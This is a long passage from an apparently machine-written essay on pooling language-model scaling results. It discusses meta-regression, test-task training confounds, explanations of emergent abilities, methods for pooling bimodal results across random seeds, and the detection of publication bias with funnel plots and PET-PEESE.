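When there are more models, regression can at least suggest which features are worth testing in an experiment. Liu and colleagues recorded the architecture and training data of 92 open models and used them to predict benchmark scores. Many developers don't publish their training data, so the team also had each model generate text from an almost empty prompt and used a classifier to estimate how much of it resembled web pages, books, code and so on. Adding such features to model size and token count improved the predictions on every benchmark, but much more on some than on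 others.

| Benchmark | Average error, size and tokens only | Average error, all features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five examples | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| MathQA | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

The errors are in percentage points, except on MathQA, where they are in hundredths of a Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answers. Even on LAMBADA, 72% of the original error remains. If average error falls in proportion to the standard deviation, the extra features explain roughly half of the variance left unexplained without them on LAMBADA and about 6% on MathQA.

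Liu and colleagues' analysis differs from a usual meta-regression. They used decision trees, which can capture complicated patterns but can't extrapolate beyond the sizes in the data, and they did not weight scores by precision or estimate a between-study variance. Their p-values, some as small as 10^−22, come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models. These p-values are therefore evidence that the improvement is stable when the data are split differently, but not that it would hold for 92 other models.

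Models trained on more than about 20–25% computer code did better on HumanEval and worse on language tasks, and a share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Something else that developers of code-heavy models do could explain this pattern, so the team trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures, and the results largely agreed with it. The prediction that more web text makes models less truthful held only partly. Accuracy on TruthfulQA moved in the expected direction, but a model trained on 50% web data had a slightly better loss than one trained on 30%. These are early tests because the models were small and their training stopped after 10 billion tokens.

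### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) started with a regression and then intervened on the feature they suspected, which was training on the test task. This means using knowledge of a benchmark's format or subject during training, for instance by including many multiple-choice questions. It differs from cheating because the model doesn't have to see any actual test questions.

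They tested 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not later training for chat. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The regression was:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the guessing rate r, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues grouped the models by family when they calculated standard errors, so they didn't treat models in the same family as independent.

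The regression alone can't establish that developers learned to get more ability out of the same compute, because a model's date stands in for everything that changed over time, including how much developers trained on test-like material. Few developers publish enough detail for anyone to measure this training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same extra training before the test, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones, so the gap between them shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

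Two further experiments support this explanation. The first gave only some of the older models extra training, which created gaps between them and the rest of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, slightly larger than the original gaps. The second changed the format of two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer and older models did about equally well when they had to judge how likely each answer was as a continuation of the question, but the newer ones were 12.0 and 11.4 points ahead when they had to pick from a list of options for the same questions. Memorised test questions would not easily explain a gap that depends on the format.

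Some of the variation between families may have the same cause. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 scored well above Llama 2 at similar compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. The extra training also lowered the compute at which older models began to beat chance on MMLU, from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰. A reviewer who pools slopes or thresholds from base models could therefore be measuring preparation for the test as well as scale.

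This interpretation assumes that every model got enough extra training that more would hardly help, and that training on test-like material after pretraining has much the same effect as including it in pretraining. The team also gave newer models the best of five learning rates for the extra training, and the MMLU gap stayed within half a point of zero. The newest models date from mid-2024, so the result can't show how much of the progress since then has come from test-like training.

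### Choosing between a regression and a rerun

A regression uses existing results and can cover dozens of study features at once, but it only shows which ones correlate with steeper slopes or higher scores. A rerun changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, so it can show what that feature does, at least in that setup and at that scale. Pearce and Song instead derived their main result from algebra and published constants, which works when the suspected cause is a difference in definitions.

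Rerunning disputed studies takes less compute than it sounds when the studies used small models. Each of Porian and colleagues' experiments with a fixed learning-rate schedule took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/3,800 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Adjusting all 56 models for the test task was also possible outside a large AI company. It took only about 10,000 H100 GPU hours because the models already existed and needed just a short stage of extra training.

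Outsiders usually have neither the compute to repeat the pretraining of the largest models nor the access to train them further. They also may not know the values of the moderators. A developer could settle some of these questions by publishing a few smaller models trained with the same recipe and reporting how much tuning each one received.

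## Emergence as a problem of metrics, random seeds and thresholds

Meta-regression can help explain why one model family has a steeper slope than another, but it assumes that a slope describes each family reasonably well. That assumption fails on emergent tasks, where performance jumps. Researchers have offered three explanations for the jumps: the scoring may turn a smooth improvement into a jump, models may have to pass a threshold before they can do the task at all, or training may succeed with some random seeds and fail with others. Each explanation calls for a different way of pooling results.

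### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

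Their most persuasive example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed to beat chance on it even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, then beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, so extrapolating from GPT-3 would have wrongly predicted no progress.

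The reported thresholds are out of date. Better data and longer training soon allowed a 13-billion-parameter model to outscore the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, and training on the test task lowers the threshold further. Wei and colleagues had warned that an ability's threshold is not fixed. Their curves also have wide gaps between model sizes. The next size down from the PaLM model that passed Word in Context had 62 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement between the two sizes would have looked like a jump.

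### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the metric. Suppose a task requires an answer of L tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability of a completely correct answer is:

exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

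| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by 19 points and exact match by about 80. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per token has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on a 500-question test, which would make it look completely unable to do the task.

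Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the tokens that need correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

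They also reviewed results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and reported that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They call this a meta-analysis, but it is a vote count. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. If most of them did, most emergent abilities would appear under those metrics whatever the cause.

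The choice of metric matters even to a reviewer who has no interest in emergence. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, the logit of exact match rises about 3.5 times as much as the logit of token accuracy. From 80% to 99%, it rises about 1.4 times as much (4.4 compared with 3.2). Two studies of the same models could therefore report very different slopes if they use different metrics. The conversion between metrics is only approximate, because errors tend to cluster. If a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match equals accuracy per token, and its curve is no sharper.

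Exact match can still be the right metric when only a complete answer is useful. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to hurdling. The height an athlete can jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly, and a race requires clearing the hurdle. The post also points out that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable steps until a model has solved it. The steps are obvious for addition, but a reviewer assessing a long piece of reasoning may have no smooth measure to use instead of exact match.

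The metric argument also leaves some cases unexplained. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. They still called metrics "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks with no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

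### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved gradually, so the paper claims a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump.

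Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same bend. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement isn't real progress. On a four-option test, a model that always puts full confidence in option A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows any ability to answer the question, and the models reached that point at the same loss of about 2.2.

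They make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline on those tasks, but they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score, so the calculation isn't conclusive. They are still right that a continuous metric has to measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability of the right answer can rise just because the model has learned what answers look like, in which case the probability of wrong answers rises too.

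Du and colleagues acknowledge that the value of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text. The question format may also explain part of the MMLU threshold, since models can beat chance earlier when they complete the text of an answer instead of choosing a letter. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

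Later evidence suggests that metrics explain only some reported cases of emergence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally. They cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also attributes many apparent jumps to scoring, but reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures.

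### Different seeds, different curves

Most of these studies trained one model per size, so their results cannot distinguish a change caused by scale from a lucky run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with 200 random seeds at each size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing almost completely.

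With the same data and settings, one seed produced a sharp jump on the counting task and another an almost straight line. Zhao and colleagues picked these two as extreme cases. They also note that sharing a seed number doesn't make runs at different model sizes related, so each curve is a series of unrelated draws. But the same is true of any published scaling curve with one run per size. The curve jumps when successive draws come from different clusters and looks smooth when they come from the same one.

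On the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain model size. But the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. So there was a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

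The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so they were not an artefact of exact match. The same held for a grammar task with 80 seeds, in which models had to turn statements into questions. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some learned a simpler wrong one and scored 0% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules.

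For a more realistic test, they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. A statistical test for multiple peaks confirmed the split in the smaller model's MMLU loss (p < 0.001), whereas its training loss had a single peak.

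This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than it may seem. The 80 versions share nearly all their pretraining, so they vary less than independently trained models would. Since guessing gives 25% accuracy, the clusters mainly separate models that answer in the right format from models that don't, and show little about what the models know.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty runs and found that ordinary benchmarks also vary much less between seeds. But runs with similar averages agreed only moderately on individual answers in two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Clustering seems most likely when a test depends on one skill that a model either acquires or doesn't.

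### Sparse attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when such a skill appears. It seems to use the same fifty Pythia runs, ten at each size, that van der Wal and colleagues studied, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence about seeds.

Short prompts tested each model on simple skills, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people a sentence refers to. A skill counted as present when the model's most probable next token was correct. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. This skill appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct token stayed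 very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump also appeared in a continuous metric.

The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to make a prediction. To repeat a string, for example, one head has to attend to the previous token and another has to locate the matching place in the first copy. These attention patterns are sparse, meaning only a few of the available tokens matter.

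To test whether the patterns cause the skill, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This recovered most of the later model's performance, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck at that point. It doesn't show that the same change would have worked much earlier in training. The team also chose the 16 heads with the largest effect on the prompt in question, which somewhat inflates the result.

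Experiments with artificial data support the explanation. In one, a model had to predict successive states of a row of cells, each of which depended only on its near neighbours. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the relevant cells, it began learning almost immediately.

Baherwani and colleagues studied only simple skills in models with fewer than one billion parameters. Even within one task, the skill appeared at different times for different prompts, so an average score over many prompts would probably rise more smoothly. A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual internal cause. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually but overall performance changed sharply.

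### Why standard pooling breaks down

Suppose that 30% of training runs at a certain size score 95% and the other 70% score 5%. The mean is 32%, and averaging the logits and converting back gives 24%. No run achieves either score. The standard deviation between runs is 41 points, so a normal distribution would peak between the two clusters, where there are no runs, and would put 95% of runs between −49% and 113%.

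Slopes fare no better. Suppose the success rate rises from 30% to 70% when compute increases tenfold, and each study trains one model at each scale. The studies would then report the following logit slopes:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Share of studies | Reported slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 49% | 5.9 |
| Fails | Fails | 21% | 0 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 21% | 0 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 9% | −5.9 |

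Some studies would show emergence, others flat performance or inverse scaling, even though all of them had sampled the same process. On a test with 500 questions, each slope would have a standard error of only about 0.3, so I² would typically exceed 99%. A reviewer who searched for moderators would be looking for causes of chance variation. The average slope would be about 2.4, a value that no single study could report.

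Averaging can also hide jumps. Suppose five model families each leap from 5% to 95%, at 10²¹, 10^21.5, 10²², 10^22.5 and 10²³ operations. Their average rises from 5% to 23%, 41%, 59%, 77% and 95%, gaining 18 points with each threefold increase in compute, even though each family improves in a single step. The same arithmetic may explain how the overall loss can fall smoothly while models acquire individual skills abruptly, a hypothesis that Barez and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both discuss.

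### What to pool instead

The simplest alternative is to pool the probability of success. The reviewer chooses a score that counts as success, records how many runs reach it at each scale, and fits a logistic curve to those counts, letting the curve differ between families. This requires several seeds per scale, because a single successful run gives a 95% Wilson interval for the success rate of 21% to 100%. The interval is 11% to 60% if 3 of 10 runs succeed, and 21% to 41% if 24 of 80 do.

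The reviewer should report the average score of the successful runs separately, because it can rise while the overall average falls. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the models grew wider, which looked like inverse scaling followed by a recovery. But the average among successful runs rose throughout, and only the probability of success fell and then recovered.

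If each family has one run per size, the reviewer can pool breakpoints instead. A breakpoint is the compute at which a family leaves chance, and its exact value is usually unknown. On Word in Context, PaLM's breakpoint lies somewhere between 3 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, while the GPT-3 and Chinchilla results give only lower bounds. The methods that medical researchers use for survival times can handle such data. Suppose the logarithms of the breakpoints follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that a family's breakpoint lies between log-compute a and b is:

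Φ((b − μ)/τ) − Φ((a − μ)/τ)

For a family that still performs at chance at log-compute c, the probability of that observation is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/τ), where μ is the typical breakpoint and τ is how much breakpoints vary between families. The reviewer chooses the μ and τ that maximize the joint probability of all the observations. Leaving out the families that never rose above chance would make the estimated breakpoint too low. Three families, one with an interval and two with only lower bounds, are far too few to estimate either μ or τ. With one run per family, τ also includes variation between random seeds, so it overstates how much the families differ.

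With many seeds, a reviewer can fit a mixture distribution, which describes both clusters at once:

f(y) = π(C)·f₁(y) + (1 − π(C))·f₀(y)

Here y is a run's score, π(C) is the probability of success at compute C, and f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of scores among successful and failed runs. These distributions can shift with scale, so the model can separate a rise in the success rate from an improvement in the successful runs. However, a mixture model is flexible enough to find two clusters in pure noise when there are only a handful of runs. If the data come from several developers, the clusters may also reflect two training recipes. Only repeated runs of the same recipe can show that the split is due to chance.

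### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results from the same checks:

| Check | Scoring | Shared threshold | Random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with a suitable continuous metric | The jump becomes a smooth rise | The bend stays | The clusters stay |
| Give small models many more questions | They score above chance | They stay at chance | Failed runs stay at chance |
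| Train new seeds at sizes near the jump | Scores gather around one value | All runs improve at about the same point | Some runs succeed and others fail |

More than one explanation can apply to the same task. In the addition experiment, no model below a minimum depth succeeded, success among deeper models depended on chance, and exact-match scoring exaggerated the gap between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also suggests checking whether a jump persists with different prompts and whether it appears in different subsets of the questions. It recommends intervening on the model's internal mechanism as well, as in the attention experiment.

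Few published studies have enough seeds and metrics for all this.

| Study | Runs per setting | Continuous metrics | What a reviewer could pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | Loss on six tasks | Rough breakpoints |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 1 | Edit distance, Brier score | Slopes under different metrics |
| Du and colleagues | 1 | On two of 12 tests | Breakpoints in loss, within one recipe |
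| Zhao and colleagues | Mostly 80 to 250 | Yes | Success rates and mixtures |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 | Computable from public checkpoints | Success rates and breakpoints |
| Baherwani and colleagues | 10 (apparently the same runs) | Probability of the correct token | Breakpoints in training time |

Other sets of repeated runs exist, but they cover few sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 runs of BERT, an older kind of language model, at one size, and ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, which is closer to a practical scale, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public.

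Repeating only the model sizes near an apparent jump would take much less compute than repeating the whole family, but three seeds per size are too few. If 30% of runs succeed, there is a 37% chance that three runs will all succeed or all fail, which would hide the split. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 3%.

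## Publication bias and selective reporting

Pooling works only if the available results are a fair sample of those researchers obtained. If a team trains a model with ten random seeds and describes only the best run, or a company announces scores only on the tests its model did well on, even a careful analysis of the published numbers will give a wrong answer. Reviewers in medicine and economics use statistical tests to look for missing results, but these tests work badly on scaling slopes. Audits of what researchers and companies chose to report are more informative.

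### How results go missing

The best-known cause of publication bias is null results going unpublished. In scaling research, a null result might be a benchmark on which larger models did no better, or a set of scores too irregular to fit a curve to. Published studies can also omit results, because researchers choose what to include after seeing the results.

| What happens | Likely effect on slopes | Likely effect on emergence |
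|---|---|---|
| Researchers don't publish flat or irregular trends | The average slope is too steep | Tasks on which every model guesses go missing, so thresholds look too low |
| Researchers choose the benchmark or metric after seeing the results | Too steep if they want to show progress | Too many jumps if they want to show emergence, too few if they want to show predictability |
| A developer reports the best of several seeds or checkpoints | Too steep if only the largest model gets several tries | The ability seems to appear at a smaller scale than it usually does |
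| Researchers tune a new method more carefully than the standard one | The difference between the two methods' curves is wrong, in a direction that depends on which sizes they tuned badly | The standard method's threshold looks too high |
| Companies publish only favourable scores | Too steep | Failures go missing, so thresholds look too low |

Reporting only the best seed inflates results most on tasks where training either succeeds or fails. If 30% of runs succeed at some size, a developer who trains ten and reports the best will report a success 97% of the time. The effect is smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge, so the best of ten seeds would score about 1.4 points above the average.

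In a field with an active dispute, people on both sides have reasons to publish striking results. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* describes how strong results in either direction can appear in print while small studies with results in the middle don't, which leaves the average without much bias. The variation between studies can still be overstated. Suppose the two middle families in the earlier invented example, with slopes of 0.7 and 0.9, had gone unpublished. The average of the other four would still be 0.8, but the estimated standard deviation of the true slopes would rise from 0.42 to 0.54. Arguments about emergence may have similarly made model families in the scaling literature look more different than they are.

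### Funnel plots and related methods

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. If all studies estimate one true effect μ and none are missing, the precise studies cluster around μ at the top and the imprecise ones spread out evenly below. About 95% of the dots should fall between two lines:

x = μ ± 1.96 × SE

If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty.

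Egger's regression tests for this lopsidedness. It fits a line to the effect sizes y_i, weighting each study by 1/SE²:

y_i = β₀ + β₁·SE_i + e_i

In a symmetric funnel, β₁ is about zero. A positive β₁ means that less precise studies report larger effects. The test assumes that effect size and standard error would be unrelated if every result were available. Economists sometimes grade the severity of publication bias by the size of β₁. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on company boards, treats a statistically significant β₁ as a sign of substantial bias if its size is between 1 and 2, and of severe bias if it is above 2.

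PET-PEESE uses the same idea to correct the average. PET, the precision-effect test, takes β₀ as the corrected estimate, because β₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error. PEESE replaces the standard error with its square:

y_i = β₀ + β₁·SE_i² + e_i

The reasoning behind PEESE is that if there is a real effect, precise studies will find it and get published anyway, so the bias should be tiny for the most precise studies and grow at an increasing rate as standard errors rise. Analysts usually report the PEESE estimate if β₀ in the PET regression differs significantly from zero, and the PET estimate if it doesn't. Both methods extrapolate to a perfectly precise study, so they rely on the assumption that the relation between effect and standard error comes only from selection and has the shape the regression specifies.

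A selection model describes the filter directly. If f(y) is the distribution of results before selection and w(y) is the relative chance that a result y gets published, the published results follow:

f*(y) = w(y)·f(y) / ∫ w(y)·f(y) dy

Here f is usually a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² + SE². Analysts often set w to 1 for results with a p-value below 0.05 and estimate a lower value for the rest, together with μ and τ². This method handles variation between studies better than Egger's regression, but it depends on choosing the right filter and needs enough studies on both sides of the cut-off.

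### Lopsided funnels with nothing missing

In a drug trial, precision depends mainly on the number of patients, and enrolling more patients shouldn't change what the drug does. The standard error of a scaling slope depends on something else as well:

SE = σ / √Σ(x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is the base-10 logarithm of run i's compute, x̄ is the average of these logarithms, and σ is the scatter of the runs around the line. Training twice as many runs at each scale lowers the standard error by about 30%, and doubling the range of compute in orders of magnitude halves it. But if the true curve bends, a wider range also changes the fitted slope.

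As an invented example, suppose every model family follows the same curve, whose logit is a constant plus 1.5x − 0.1x², where x counts tenfold increases in compute. The logit slope is 1.4 over the first tenfold increase, then 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 over the next three. Each study starts at the same small scale and trains five evenly spaced runs, with a scatter of 0.15 logits. Studies with bigger budgets reach larger scales.

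| Range of compute | Standard error of the slope | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.190 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 0.095 | 1.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.063 | 1.2 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.047 | 1.1 |

Egger's regression on these values gives a β₁ of 2.6, which counts as severe bias on the economists' scale. With five studies at each range, β₁ would typically be about four standard errors from zero. PET gives a "corrected" slope of 1.0, which is lower than the expected slope of any study, and PEESE gives 1.12. Yet every study was published, and every slope is right for its range. The corrections don't help a forecaster either, because the slope over the next tenfold increase would be 0.6.

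If the curve steepened with scale, the funnel would lean the other way, and a reviewer might suspect that researchers were hiding impressive results. The reviewer could add the midpoint of each study's compute range to the regression. But when every study starts with small models, the midpoint and the standard error change together, and the regression may not be able to separate their effects. It is safer to refit all the studies over a range of compute they share.

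Logit slopes have a further problem, because a slope and its standard error are mathematically linked. In the earlier worked example, the slope was 1.79 with a standard error of 0.22. If the larger model had scored 95% instead of 70% on the same test, the slope would have been 4.03 and the standard error 0.28. Steeper slopes therefore tend to have larger standard errors even when nobody suppresses results.

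*Meta-analysis parameters computation* (2020) warns that variation between model families can also distort a funnel plot. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.42, studies with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.19 will spread by 0.42 at the top of the plot and 0.46 at the bottom, so the dots will form a column instead of a funnel. Egger's weights don't account for this variation, so one precisely measured family with an unusual slope can tilt the regression line.

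Selective reporting is harder to detect when many estimates come from the same few studies. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026), a meta-analysis in economics, found no sign of asymmetry among the 81 estimates from its best-designed studies (p = 0.97). But those estimates came from only eight studies, and the paper concludes that the test could neither detect selection nor rule it out. A scaling review with dozens of benchmark slopes from a few laboratories would have the same problem.

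The electricity study also counted how many results fell just above and just below the usual threshold for significance. It found no excess above the threshold, even among the observational studies, where less precise results did differ systematically from more precise ones. The study attributes this to researchers selecting results for their size and sign, regardless of significance. Selection in scaling research probably doesn't depend on significance either. A slope of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.1, for example, is 14 standard errors from zero, so researchers don't need to search for a significant result. They are more likely to favour a clean fit or a surprising shape, which a selection model with a cut-off at p = 0.05 would not detect.

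The likely direction of publication bias is sometimes enough to support a useful conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They argue that publication bias would favour studies showing gains, so it probably doesn't explain a loss. Similarly, if researchers leave flat trends unpublished, the average published slope will be too steep, so this bias is unlikely to explain a shallow average. A reviewer can also calculate how much missing evidence would change a result. In the six-family example, six unpublished families with slopes of zero and the same precision would halve the average of 0.8. Whether that is plausible depends on how many families developers have trained without describing them.

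### Selection that reverses a trend

The clearest example of selection distorting a scaling curve comes from medical machine learning. In published studies that use brain scans or speech to diagnose neurological conditions, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients rises, even though more data shouldn't make a properly trained model worse. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, attribute the pattern to two causes: repeatedly adjusting a model against the same test set inflates its score, and researchers publish only if the accuracy is high enough. Both problems are worst when samples are small.

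Their model of a team's accuracy with n patients is:

y = A + α·n^β + w

A is the accuracy with unlimited data, and α and β are negative, so true accuracy rises with n. The error w has a mean of ζ/√n, which represents overfitting to the test set, and a standard deviation of c/√n. A team publishes only if y exceeds a threshold.

In one simulation, with A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5, true accuracy rises from about 65% with 20 patients to 77% with 1,000. If teams published only results above 80%, average published accuracy would fall from about 87% to 81% over the same range, and a reviewer who plotted the published results would see inverse scaling.

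Saidi and colleagues use truncated regression to undo this, estimating the curve while allowing for the missing results below the threshold. The method recovered the true curve closely in their simulations. They then applied it to published studies and compared the estimated limits with later, larger studies.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | Patients and controls in later study |
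|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The later result falls inside the interval in two cases out of three. In the autism case, the correction apparently didn't go far enough. The method assumes that one learning curve describes a whole field, whatever models the teams used, which is a strong assumption even for brain scans. It would also need changes to work on language models, because a diagnostic study with more patients usually has a larger test set and so a less noisy score, while language models are scored on the same test however much compute went into training them.

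### Weak baselines and unreported comparisons

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, audited research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a learned solver with a standard numerical method, and 76 of them claimed that the learned solver outperformed the standard one. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, usually by comparing a fast, less accurate solver with a slow, highly accurate one, or by choosing an inefficient standard method.

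They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one of the other three, the advantage over it shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. They chose mainly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how often researchers leave out bad news. They took a random sample of 60 articles that use physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods for this sort of problem. Only five (8%) mentioned the speed comparison in the abstract, and only seven (12%) mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 61 (80%) put the comparison in the abstract. Some of the 60 articles may have had aims other than speed, but those aims would have to explain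 the large gap between 8% and 80%. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting rather than proof.

Weak baselines also occur in language-model research. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that their real advantages over AdamW, the standard choice, were much smaller than earlier papers had reported. Many of the claimed speedups came from poor hyperparameter tuning. With fair tuning, even the best alternatives were only modestly faster, and their speedup shrank with scale, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone who applied a speedup reported for small models to large ones would therefore have started with an inflated figure and missed its decline with scale.

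Evidence from less similar fields shows that selection is common but doesn't show how strong it is in scaling research. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found a significantly asymmetric funnel plot across 47 papers, but those papers reported experiments on people, where precision depends on the number of participants. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues that found positive results in 96% of standard papers and 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Part of that gap may exist because researchers use registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Scaling research also has some protection against selection that psychology lacked, since a paper showing that scaling laws fail can attract a lot of attention.

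### What companies choose to report

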